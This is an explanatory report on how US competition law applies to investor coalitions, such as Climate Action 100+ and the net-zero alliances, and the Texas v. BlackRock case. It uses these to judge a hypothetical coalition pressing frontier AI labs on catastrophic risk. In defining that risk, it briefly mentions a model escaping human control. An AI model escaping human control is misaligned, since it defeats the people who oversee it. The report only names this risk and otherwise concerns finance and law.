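# Antitrust law, anti-ESG pressure and joint investor action on catastrophic AI risk

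## How investors press companies together, and the competition rules that apply

An investor coalition is a group of investors that coordinates what it asks of the companies its members own or finance. Churches, pension funds and asset managers have worked this way since the 1970s, and the biggest recent coalitions formed over climate change. The US Congress investigated one of them, Climate Action 100+, and Texas led a group of states that sued three of the largest asset managers over their pressure on coal companies. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now develop the most capable general AI models. Some investors may want to press these "frontier labs" on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, cripples essential infrastructure or escapes human control. If several investors agree on what to ask of the labs,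 they could be practicing stewardship (responsible ownership) or forming a cartel (a pact among rivals to limit competition). Under US law, the distinction depends on who agreed with whom and whether the labs still compete as hard afterwards.

### Why investors act together, and with what tools

Even a big investor owns very little of a frontier lab. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*, from Gulf News, reports that Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. At that price, a $1 billion holding is less than 0.06% of the company. An investor of that size who pays staff to argue for better safety testing bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of any gain, while the other shareholders get the rest for free. Splitting the cost makes the work worth doing. A company can also ignore a letter from one small shareholder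 more easily than a joint letter from fifty.

In *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores companies on their social performance and convenes a coalition on AI ethics, adds two practical reasons for investors to act together. Companies that receive several uncoordinated approaches cite "engagement fatigue" and answer none of them. Investors who pool what they learn from each other and from outside researchers are also better prepared for meetings.

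The mildest way for investors to press a company is to meet privately with its investor-relations staff or directors. Letters and public statements come next. Investors can then file a shareholder proposal, which is a request put to a vote at the annual meeting, and vote against directors who do not respond. All of this counts as engagement. Refusing to fund the company is a different kind of pressure, in which investors decline to buy new shares or lend until it changes course.

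Shareholder proposals have become harder to use in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to tell companies whether they could safely leave a proposal off the ballot. It suspended that process in November 2025 and left companies to decide for themselves, according to *Shareholder Action for a Better Future* (2026) by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of faith- and values-based investors. One ICCR member, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, sued the company Axon to keep its proposal on political spending on the ballot, and Axon settled by agreeing to disclose the spending. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that few companies ended up in court, but many worried about being sued. By September the SEC planned to rescind the proposal rule, a plan that Wokaty (2026) protested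 in *ICCR's Statement on the SEC Plan to Rescind the Shareholder Resolution Rule*. If the rule is rescinded, more engagement will probably move into private meetings, where outsiders will find it harder to tell a conversation from a deal.

### Who finances the frontier labs

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first of the leading model developers to go public. It raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

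Anthropic's largest outside owners are the cloud companies Amazon and Google. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts their stakes at 14.7% and 13.7%. Amazon's share would reach 23.8% if it converted all of its notes (loans that can turn into shares). Both companies hold non-voting stock, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD joined a $26 billion private placement alongside the listing. Venture and sovereign funds also hold stakes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts ICONIQ Capital's at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at more than $14 billion, and reports that Coatue Management and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, each invested $4.5 billion or more. These are press estimates, because Anthropic's prospectus does not name most holders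 below 5%.

OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to ABC News's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but then postponed the listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since told a Wall Street Journal conference that he thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, an unsigned newsletter post. OpenAI gave the same figure when it restructured in October 2025, but later fundraising may have diluted Microsoft's stake.

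Ordinary savers invest in AI companies through index funds, which hold every company in a market index. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds all three parent companies, along with Meta. Ownership of several competitors by one investor is called horizontal shareholding. The large index managers therefore have stakes in competing AI developers without needing to form a coalition.

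Owning shares in a lab gives investors little say over it. At Anthropic, a trust appoints most of the board and an entity called Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside shareholders could therefore lose every contested ballot even if they all voted together. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor coalition that wanted more than a hearing would have to use money or the cloud companies' computing power as leverage, and both are legally riskier than a vote. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers and competitors as well as its shareholders, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came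 through their clouds and Microsoft's. If Google joined other investors in telling Anthropic to slow down, a court would see a competitor among them.

### What investor groups have asked about AI

The largest joint effort is the World Benchmarking Alliance's Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. In November 2025 it had 64 investor members with $11.3 trillion under management, led by Amundi, Boston Common Asset Management, Candriam and Fidelity International. Its members ask companies to publish ethical principles for AI, set up governance and oversight, show how they apply the principles, and assess their systems' effects, especially on human rights.

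Of the 76 large technology companies that the members had approached since 2022, 52 responded and 31 agreed to a virtual meeting. Among the five largest, only Microsoft took an active part. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta mostly did not, nor did Nvidia, so the coalition has had least success with the companies closest to frontier AI. In its first phase, 19 of 44 targeted companies published their first AI principles. The alliance, which convenes the coalition and produced this count, treats it as a sign of influence but describes the link as a correlation. Some companies told the alliance privately that the pressure had hastened their decision, but many may have published principles anyway as AI became a public issue.

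The coalition's methods matter as much for competition law as its requests. Members share a platform that records progress with each company. They also meet in working groups on chipmakers, telecoms operators and online platforms, where they discuss whether one standard should apply to a whole group of firms. A hostile lawyer could describe that as organising rivals. The coalition could reply that its requests concern disclosure and oversight, and leave each company free to decide what to build, how much of it and at what price.

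ICCR, a coalition of more than 300 institutional investors, works on narrower AI topics: surveillance, autonomous weapons, algorithmic harm in health care, and data centre energy use. Its Investor Alliance for Human Rights has over 150 members with more than $9 trillion in assets. In the past year, 24 investors used a published scorecard on digital rights to approach ten technology companies, and nine of the approaches led to active talks.

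Other groups put their demands to a shareholder vote. Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led proposals on AI-generated misinformation at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, and the one at Microsoft won 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted down three proposals on AI risk, each from a different filer, two of them conservative groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). In 2026 the Canadian shareholder association SHARE (2026) joined Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension in asking Alphabet's board to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. As You Sow, the Presbyterian Church (USA), Mercy Investments and Trillium Asset Management filed proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet on whether the companies' data centres fit their climate commitments, according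 to As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech's AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026).

These efforts have not won shareholder votes. A 2026 proposal for an outside assessment of AI-generated falsehoods at Alphabet took 9.30%, as recorded in *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network. Amazon said a data-centre proposal there got less support than a similar one a year earlier, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Founders' extra votes explain only part of this. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recounts the votes without the shares that carry ten votes each, and only two results change, one on executive pay and one on equal voting rights. Ordinary shareholders therefore also rejected the AI proposals. The defeats also reflect a wider retreat, as shareholders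 filed fewer proposals at the big technology companies in 2026, especially on social topics, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

None of these joint demands addresses catastrophic risk, and no other investor coalition appears to have made a public demand about it. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet comes closest in its language, warning of an "existential threat", but Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* shows that the phrase refers to the survival of generative AI as a product. Formal board oversight of AI could cover catastrophic risk, though SHARE and its partners stressed harm to users' human rights. The labs have gone further than their shareholders, with both OpenAI and Anthropic floating international coordination to slow the whole industry in June 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star.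 The law below therefore has to be applied to a hypothetical coalition on catastrophic risk.

### The competition rules

The main statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which the Supreme Court has long read to mean unreasonable restraint. It applies only where there is an agreement. Two bakers who agree to charge $5 a loaf break the law, but a baker who sees a competitor's price and decides alone to match it does not. Likewise, investors who each decide independently to vote for a safety proposal do not violate Section 1, even if they all vote the same way. The PRI's entry for the Alphabet oversight proposal, *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, includes a disclaimer that shareholders should vote according to their own policies. Such disclaimers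 are mainly for securities law purposes, but they also help to show that no investor promised another a vote.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are unlawful whatever their effects or motives. Three plumbers who divide a town among themselves, for example, lose in court even if they can prove that customers now wait less for repairs. The rule also covers price fixing and plain output restrictions, in which rivals agree to produce, sell or develop less than they would under competition. An agreement among AI labs to train fewer models would at least resemble an output restriction.

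Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If two rival florists shared a delivery van, a court would ask whether they have enough of the local trade to raise prices, whether the van cuts costs or improves service, and whether they could have made the same savings with less cooperation. Plaintiffs lose most cases under this rule, usually because they cannot prove harm to competition, so the court's choice of rule matters a great deal. Only benefits to competition count, which is a problem for investors who act for the sake of public safety.

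A group boycott is an agreement to refuse to deal with someone, for example when a town's three wedding venues agree to turn away any couple who hires a discount caterer. Courts apply the per se rule to some boycotts, typically those in which direct competitors with market power cut a rival off from something it needs, and the rule of reason to others. Investors compete to supply capital. If they jointly refused to fund a lab until it met their terms, a plaintiff would call that a group boycott, and the outcome would depend heavily on how much of the lab's possible funding the group controlled.

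In a hub-and-spoke agreement, rivals reach their deal through a common party. For example, a landlord who rents to all three cafés on a square might persuade each to close at six by assuring it that the other two will do the same. The landlord is the hub and his talks with each café are the spokes, but the case depends on the rim, the understanding among the cafés themselves. If each café agreed for its own reasons and would have closed early regardless of the others, a court would normally see three separate deals and apply the rule of reason to them. An investor coalition that meets OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn is in the landlord's position. The coalition takes a serious risk if it tells one lab that the lab will slow down only when the others do.

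Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring shares where the effect may be substantially to lessen competition. It covers partial stakes as well as full mergers, and it does not require an agreement. The owner of one of a village's two petrol stations might break it by buying a third of the other, since she would then lose money on her stake by undercutting it. The Act's investment safe harbour protects people who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to lessen competition. It covers a teacher whose pension includes shares in both petrol companies and who leaves the prices to their managers. It is much less clear whether it covers an asset manager that holds shares in several AI developers and presses all of them to hold back a class of model.

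The Department of Justice enforces these rules through civil cases under both Acts and can prosecute the worst violations of Section 1 as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission can bring only civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law, including on behalf of their residents, and under their own states' competition statutes, so the legal risk remains even if federal enforcers change their position. Private parties can sue if the violation injured them in the way the law aims to prevent. For example, a business might sue if it paid more for AI services because labs had agreed to restrict them, or a lab might sue if a boycott deprived it of funding.

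A private plaintiff who wins can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees. If customers overpaid by $100 million, the damages are $300 million. The plaintiff may collect all of it from any one member of the conspiracy, and federal law gives that member no right to make the others pay their share. A church pension fund with a tiny holding in a lab could in theory owe the whole sum. Its lawyers may well advise it to stay out of a coalition even if they expect it would win if sued.

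## Congress, Climate Action 100+ and the departures of 2024

In February 2024 several of the world's largest asset managers left Climate Action 100+, the biggest investor coalition on climate change, or reduced their involvement. No court had found that the coalition broke the law, but Republicans in Congress were investigating it as a cartel, and the coalition had just begun to ask more of its members. A coalition on catastrophic AI risk would want the votes of the same asset managers, so it would need to avoid whatever drove them away.

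### How the coalition worked

Five investor networks, including the PRI and the Boston non-profit Ceres, launched Climate Action 100+ in December 2017, building on an idea from CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. By June 2023 more than 700 investors with $68 trillion under management had signed up, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Signatory Handbook* (2023). That total overstates the coalition's weight because it counts everything a member manages, whatever the clients who own the money think about climate change, and may count a pension fund's money again under the firm that invests it. The coalition bars members from telling a company that $68 trillion backs their requests.

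The coalition first picked 100 target companies, the heaviest emitters among the world's largest listed firms. It then added others that members thought posed the greatest risk to their portfolios. By 2021 the list had 166 companies, which together produced about 80% of the world's industrial emissions, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Unsustainable and Unoriginal* (2024). The list has since grown to about 170. It includes Exxon, Chevron and Dow, along with airlines, carmakers and electric utilities.

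Every member signs a statement asking these companies to have their boards take responsibility for climate risk, to disclose their climate risks, and to cut emissions across their supply chains in line with the Paris Agreement, which implies net zero by 2050 or sooner. Since 2023, members have also asked the companies to carry out a plan for dealing with their climate risks.

Asset managers that join Climate Action 100+ must engage with at least one company a year. Pension funds and other asset owners can just add their names as supporters and ask their managers to take part. A lead investor runs the talks with each company, and contributing investors help with research, letters and meetings. The coalition encourages the lead to meet the company at least twice a year. A member can also approach a company alone as an "individual engager" if it reports its progress and stays in touch with the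 lead.

Outside researchers score each company against a public benchmark, using data the company has published. If talks stall, members can file shareholder proposals or vote against directors, and the coalition flags on its website the votes it considers important. Climate Action 100+ (2024) reports that by February 2024, 77% of the target companies had pledged to reach net zero by 2050, at least for their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, and 93% had a board committee overseeing climate risk. As with the companies that published AI principles, nobody knows how many would have acted anyway.

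In June 2023 Climate Action 100+ announced a second phase, to run until 2030. Lead investors now had to file a yearly plan, including what they might do if the company refused to act. The coalition also expected them to report how they voted on flagged proposals and why, where this was lawful, practical and consistent with their own policies. Some members could take on a whole sector, working with policymakers and several companies on common obstacles. This role is the most delicate for competition law, because one investor may make the same request to companies that compete with each other. François Humbert, the Generali manager who chaired the steering committee, presented the extra transparency as a source of accountability in *Climate Action 100+ Announces Second Phase*, from IGCC, one of the coalition's five founding networks.

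### What the rules said about acting independently

The handbook opens with a disclaimer that the coalition does not seek collective decisions on buying, selling or voting shares, and that members "must always act completely independently" in setting their strategies. Members may not share commercially sensitive information that is not public, speak for one another without consent, or jointly refuse to deal with a company. They can leave at any time. The coalition posted the same terms separately as its *Disclaimer* (2023).

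Other parts of the handbook encourage closer coordination. Under a "no surprises" principle, members should tell each other early what they plan to do. When several investors want to lead on the same company, the coalition considers whether each can announce its votes in advance. Leads hold meetings with the contributing investors "to encourage alignment", and the coalition can remove a member that does not take part. Members also say they will use both their shares and their bonds to press companies, so the commitment covers lending as well as share ownership.

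Together, these rules describe investors who agreed on what to ask for but kept control over their own votes. That commitment is weaker than a promise to vote as a bloc but stronger than the disclaimer suggests. The disclaimer would help members in court only if they had followed it, so the private emails and minutes mattered more than the handbook.

### The House investigation

On 6 December 2022 Jim Jordan, then the senior Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, and several colleagues wrote to the steering committee of Climate Action 100+. They demanded documents and said the coalition "seems to work like a cartel", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Launch Antitrust Investigation Into Climate-Obsessed Corporate ‘Cartel’* (2022). The first demands went to Ceres and CalPERS. When Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, Jordan became the committee's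 chairman and gained the power to issue subpoenas.

The committee asked 13 organisations for documents and subpoenaed nine of them. It subpoenaed Ceres first, in June 2023. In November it subpoenaed As You Sow and the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a body that advises financial firms on climate targets. In December it subpoenaed Vanguard, Arjuna Capital, BlackRock, State Street, and the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote. Arjuna's proposal on AI misinformation went to a vote at Microsoft that same month. The committee collected more than 2.5 million pages.

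In *Climate Control* (June 2024), Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued that every member of Climate Action 100+ had agreed to push companies towards net zero, and that a company can get there only by producing less. Members had therefore in effect agreed to restrict output, which raises prices. On this view, the cartel enforced its agreement through shareholder proposals and votes against directors. The staff added that good intentions were no excuse, because the Supreme Court has held that social aims do not make a restraint of trade lawful.

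Their best evidence concerns pressure on the asset managers. Minutes from March 2020 show that the steering committee discussed having pension funds "aggressively exert pressure on asset managers" to vote in line with the coalition's goals. An internal paper from the same month credited clients with BlackRock's decision to join. Japan's public pension fund had moved $50 billion away from BlackRock, and the insurer Scottish Widows had insisted on writing Climate Action 100+ into its contract. Clients are entitled to choose managers who vote the way they like, but these documents weaken the claim that each manager joined and voted entirely on its own judgment.

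The evidence on output is weaker. A 2020 strategy paper anticipated a time when every target company had either committed to net zero or gone out of business because investors no longer gave it capital. The closest thing to a request for less output is a 2022 paper on aviation, which included capping some air travel at 2019 levels. The staff read it as a call for 12% fewer flights. The passages on eating less beef and the phrase about keeping fossil fuels in the ground don't show what members asked of a company, because the passages come from the World Resources Institute, a research group, and the phrase comes from a draft profile that Ceres prepared for a funder.

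The committee's Democrats answered on the same day. They argued that members had made no agreement of the kind Section 1 forbids, because each could ignore the coalition's requests or leave. If there was an agreement, they said, a court should apply the rule of reason, and better information about climate risk helps investors compare companies. They also doubted that the members had a motive to harm oil companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own large stakes in those companies and cannot easily sell them from index funds, so damaging the companies would cost their own clients money. The Democrats added that members could not be boycotting companies if they held the shares in order to influence them.

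The freedom to leave does not rule out an agreement, because members can agree without a binding contract. The Democrats also cited record US oil and gas production, but output can rise and still be lower than it would have been without an agreement. Their stronger point was that the Republicans had not taken their case to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission.

The Democrats also traced the investigation to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank with oil and gas funding. In 2021 it published a legal plan for attacking coalitions that press companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. One of its officials later described getting state legislators to subpoena "truckloads" of documents for attorneys general to search. This history suggests that demanding the documents was part of the aim, though it does not make the legal theory wrong. In *Climate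 Risks and Antitrust* (2024), the law firm Morgan Lewis found that the two reports showed a deep political divide but also offered some guidance on how firms can lawfully set joint ESG goals.

A second Republican report, published in December 2024, dealt with Exxon, where the small fund Engine No. 1 had won three board seats in 2021. According to Insurance Journal's *House Committee Says It Finds Evidence of ‘Climate Cartel’* (2024), the report alleged that a cartel of financial firms and activists tried to replace directors after Exxon refused to make climate pledges. Climate Action 100+ had flagged the vote, and in an internal case study it credited the win partly to the flag. Later that month the committee wrote to more than 60 American asset managers about their membership of a separate net-zero group. By then Texas and other states had sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, and from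 2025 the main dispute was in court.

### Who left, and what they said

Five large American asset managers withdrew from Climate Action 100+ or cut back their involvement within about two weeks. The asset figures below for the first three come from a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024), and those for the other two come from the House Judiciary Committee. An AFP report, *Big firms with $7 tn exit climate investment pressure group* (2024), gives a different figure for State Street, $3.7 trillion.

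| Manager | Assets | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Asset Management | $3.1 trillion | Left, 15 February | It had built its own stewardship team, with 40 sustainable investing specialists |
| State Street Global Advisors | $4.1 trillion | Left, 15 February | The second phase did not fit its independent approach to voting and engagement |
| BlackRock | $6.6 trillion of about $10 trillion | Moved its membership to BlackRock International, 15 February | The new commitment to use client assets to cut emissions raised legal issues, particularly in the US |
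| PIMCO | $1.9 trillion | Announced its exit, 16 February | It ran its own engagement on sustainability |
| Invesco | $1.6 trillion | Left, 1 March | Its existing approach served clients better |

In its letter to the steering committee, BlackRock (2024) said that under the new arrangement its international arm would take part only by engaging with companies on its own, and would press them to decarbonise only for clients who had asked for it. The arm would share only public information about its talks and votes.

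Together the five removed about $17 trillion in assets, a quarter of the coalition's headline total. Vanguard and Fidelity had never joined, so none of the five largest American managers was now a full member. Banking Dive still found Goldman Sachs' fund arm on the list in February, but it left that August. ESG Dive reported that by December the Republican staff had counted more than 70 departures and named competition law duties among the reasons.

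The coalition survived the departures, and it said that 60 investors with about $3 trillion had joined since the second phase began. It had 391 asset managers among its signatories in July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Climate Action 100+*. Subtracting the five firms from the 2023 total and adding the newcomers leaves about $54 trillion, and the smaller departures would lower that further. The coalition still expects yearly engagement plans from its lead investors, according to its *Engagement Process* page, and it added to the handbook in April 2025, according to *Interested in joining?*.

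### The net-zero alliances

Three related groups, which had asked members to change their own business as well as press other companies, fared worse. State attorneys general had the most leverage over insurers, because states regulate insurance. In May 2023, 23 Republican attorneys general accused members of the insurers' alliance of breaking state insurance laws, and at least three insurers left that month. The alliance disbanded in April 2024, and a looser forum replaced it. The largest American banks quit the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the end of 2024. The remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming in April 2025, and the alliance closed that October. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which once had more than 315 members with $57 trillion, lost Vanguard in December 2022 and BlackRock in January 2025. It suspended its work days after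 BlackRock left, and late in 2025 it announced that it would restart without requiring members to aim for net zero by 2050.

### Why the managers left

Jordan called the first exits "big wins for freedom and the American economy", according to Financial Advisor. Critics of the managers also largely attributed the exits to political pressure. In a statement from the NYC Comptroller (2024), Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, accused the firms of caving in to right-wing politicians. The House Democrats described a chilling effect. This agreement is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because Republicans wanted credit for the exits and Democrats wanted to show harm.

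None of the firms blamed politics for their exits. They had good reason not to, since they manage money for pension funds in both Republican and Democratic states. Some Republican states had already stopped doing business with financial firms over climate, while Lander said that his office would consider the exits when it allocated investments. A firm that feared an antitrust suit would also have been unwise to say so in public, because a plaintiff could use the statement against it in a suit over its years of membership. The firms' silence about politics and antitrust is therefore weak evidence that neither influenced their decisions.

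The dates also do not show whether firms left because of the new terms or because of pressure from Congress. The coalition announced its second phase in June 2023 and gave existing members until June 2024 to accept it. The subpoenas to BlackRock and State Street came between those dates, in December 2023. Only 13 firms had left before February 2024, so something had changed, but either motive would have produced exits in early 2024.

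Comparing the firms indicates that the second phase was more than a pretext for leaving. The committee had not sent document demands to JPMorgan, PIMCO or Invesco, so subpoenas cannot fully explain the departures, although a group of state attorneys general had questioned most of the largest managers in March 2023. Rives (2024) reported for S&P Global that all three firms that acted on 15 February stayed in the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative at the time, even though the committee was attacking that group too. If they had only wanted to placate Republicans, they would probably have left both.

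Climate Action 100+ disputed that it had changed much. Replying to the departures, it said it had always asked companies to cut emissions as well as disclose them, which is true of the signed statement. But a manager could justify disclosure requests to almost any client, whereas committing client assets to cutting emissions was harder to defend to a client who had never asked for that. Kirsten Spalding of Ceres told Reuters that the coalition had expected some members to find the new focus uncomfortable and leave.

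The legal worry also went beyond antitrust. BlackRock mainly objected to making one commitment across all its clients' money, which is a question of its duty to each client. In its letter, it also mentioned competition law and the rules that limit how far a large shareholder can push companies and still count as passive. BlackRock kept its international arm in the coalition, which is consistent with a worry about American law, but it said too that most clients with net-zero targets were outside the US.

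In one private account, antitrust was the main concern. Christopher Ailman, then investment chief of CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, wrote to colleagues after a call with BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, on 16 February. According to CalSTRS's *BLACKROCK & others out of CA 100+* (2024), emails posted by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, Fink told Ailman that the new joint pledge was an antitrust violation in the US. Fink predicted that almost every American firm would leave once its lawyers had read the terms. The account is second-hand, and it dates the new requirement to October, four months after the coalition announced it. Fink was also explaining himself to a large investor. Still, the emails show that BlackRock was using the antitrust argument in private while it stressed its duty to clients in public.

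JPMorgan said it left because it could do the work itself, which is plausible but does not explain the timing. A firm with 40 specialists gains much less from sharing costs than a church fund with none, so it has less reason to accept legal risk. A coalition on AI would face the same problem and would probably lose its biggest members first, keeping the small ones, which need its help most and have the fewest votes.

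The most likely explanation is that the new terms made managers decide again whether to belong, and the investigations made them more cautious when they did. BlackRock's later exit from the asset managers' initiative is easier to explain, because that group had not toughened its terms. In a letter to clients, BlackRock said that belonging to such groups had confused people about its practices and brought "legal inquiries from various public officials". Texas and its allies had sued BlackRock two months earlier and cited its membership as evidence, according to ESG Today's *BlackRock Exits Net Zero Coalition*. Vanguard, another defendant, has since settled. The cost of defending its membership was reason enough for BlackRock to leave, whether or not a court would have found that membership unlawful.

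## The case that joint investor pressure is a cartel: Texas v. BlackRock

On 27 November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in a federal court in Texas. According to Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock, Vanguard Accused of Antitrust Violations by Texas* (2024), the states claimed that the three asset managers used their combined market power and membership of climate groups to press coal producers to cut output, and that the resulting shortages raised electricity bills. Two more states joined in January 2025. Vanguard has since settled, while BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. No court has found that any of the three broke antitrust law. But the judge has ruled that joint pressure by shareholders on rival companies can amount to an antitrust violation, and a lawyer challenging an investor coalition on AI would probably cite his opinion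 first.

### The enforcers' theory

If the chief executives of several coal companies met and agreed to dig less coal, the agreement would be unlawful per se. The states argue that investors who own large stakes in all those companies, and who agree to push each of them to dig less, get the same result without the executives ever meeting, and customers still pay higher prices. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, accused the asset managers of creating an "investment cartel", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

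An investor who owns shares in rival companies can gain when one of them cuts output, even if that company's own profit falls. Suppose two mines each sell 100 tonnes at $10 a tonne and spend $6 a tonne on digging, so each makes $400. If one cuts its output to 80 tonnes and the price rises to $10.80, its profit falls to $384 while its rival's rises to $480. A sensible executive wouldn't make that cut voluntarily, because the benefit goes to the competitor. But a shareholder with equal stakes in both mines would welcome it, because their combined profit rises from $800 to $864.

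One manager with a tenth of the shares could fail to get this, because a board can ignore a holder of that size. Ignoring three managers who together hold a third of the shares is much harder. So the states' main evidence that the three worked together is that they joined the same climate groups.

The states say that the managers acted both out of concern for the climate and for profit. These motives would eventually lead to different behavior, because a manager who wanted net zero would want coal sales and profits to shrink towards nothing, while one who wanted cartel profits would keep the mines open at a lower output. Over the three years that the states measured, though, both would have behaved in much the same way.

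### What the states alleged

Thirteen states signed the amended complaint of 16 January 2025: Texas, Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Louisiana, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wyoming. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas summarised their allegations in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The allegations concern nine publicly traded coal producers, including Peabody Energy, Arch Resources and CONSOL Energy. Together the three managers held between 24.94% and 34.19% of each of seven of these companies, and 10.85% and 8.30% of the other two. BlackRock was the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine.

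The states said that the pressure had damaged the markets for thermal coal, which power stations burn, and for coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a mining region in Wyoming. Between 2019 and 2022 the average price of thermal coal rose by 25.5%, while listed producers cut their output by 19.2%. In the basin the price rose by 21.2% and listed producers' output fell by 18.2%. The basin's privately held producers, in which the three managers had no such stakes, raised their output by 6.1%.

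That last figure is the states' best evidence, because the private companies sold the same coal into the same market and responded to the higher price as competitors normally would. It does not show why the listed companies behaved differently. They may have held back because of climate pressure, or because their shareholders wanted dividends rather than new mines. The second reason would be lawful if each company decided for itself.

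BlackRock and Vanguard joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day in 2021, and State Street followed a few weeks later. Members promised a stewardship strategy, "with a clear escalation and voting policy", that was consistent with net zero for all the assets they managed. The networks that ran the initiative also expected members to stop all support for companies expanding thermal coal. BlackRock and State Street had joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020. In its 2023 guidance for mining companies, the coalition accepted that on a path to net zero "coal production declines towards zero". Vanguard never joined the coalition, but it wrote in a 2021 paper that meeting the Paris targets would require companies to produce less thermal coal.

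The states then alleged that the managers acted on these commitments. BlackRock and State Street voted against directors at several of the coal companies, or withheld their votes. Vanguard disclosed that it had met the management of at least four of the companies between 2021 and 2023.

BlackRock explained these votes by citing inadequate climate disclosures and targets, and State Street cited inadequate disclosures. Neither mentioned coal output. The states linked these complaints to output by alleging that a coal company has no realistic way to cut its emissions except by producing less. That is close to true of a mine, but a similar link would be harder to show for a lab that investors had asked to do more safety testing, since the lab could test more and still release as many models. The link would be easier to show if the investors also asked the lab to hold back any model that failed.

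### Influence, votes and the safe harbour

The managers asked Kernodle to dismiss the case before the two sides had exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they describe a plausible breach of the law. In his opinion of 1 August 2025, Kernodle concluded that most of the states' claims met that test. He did not decide whether the managers had conspired, and he warned that the states "may ultimately be unable to prove" their claims.

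The managers had built up their holdings over many years, and they argued that the states' Section 7 claim failed to tie any harm to a particular purchase. Kernodle answered that Section 7 covers keeping shares as well as buying them, so the states could rely on each manager's entire stake. A shareholder can therefore violate Section 7 long after a harmless purchase if it starts to use the shares differently.

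He then asked whether the managers had enough influence to affect what the companies did, which does not require control. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had violated Section 7 with a 23% stake in General Motors, which bought paints and fabrics from it. The court noted that a 23% stake gives more influence when many small holders own the rest. Kernodle pointed out that the three managers together held more than 23% of seven of the nine coal companies and were generally the largest shareholders.

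The comparison is weak because du Pont was a single company, while the coal figures add up the stakes of three firms that compete for clients. The combined stake matters only if the three acted together, which the states still have to prove. Otherwise, each manager's own stake has to support the claim. The same would be true of an AI coalition with hundreds of members. Its combined holding in Alphabet or Microsoft might look impressive in a complaint, but a plaintiff should have to show that the members used their shares as a block.

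Kernodle considered three kinds of conduct together when he assessed how the managers had used their shares. They had joined groups whose goals meant less coal, repeated those goals in public, and then voted or held meetings to pursue them. He thought it plausible that the managers "did what they publicly said they were going to do". The public commitments helped the states show the purpose of the votes, although such commitments usually help investors defend themselves because cartels prefer secrecy.

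The two sides disagreed about which year to use as the baseline for judging harm to competition. Coal output collapsed in 2020, at least partly because of the pandemic. From 2020 to 2022, overall output rose in both markets, which the managers said disproved any cartel. Measured from 2019, the listed companies' output fell. The states argued that 2019 was the last normal year, and Kernodle accepted this for the purposes of the motion. He added that even a company with rising output might have produced more without the pressure. He declined to decide whether coal's long decline explained the figures. These questions could decide the case, and economists on both sides will have to argue them at trial.

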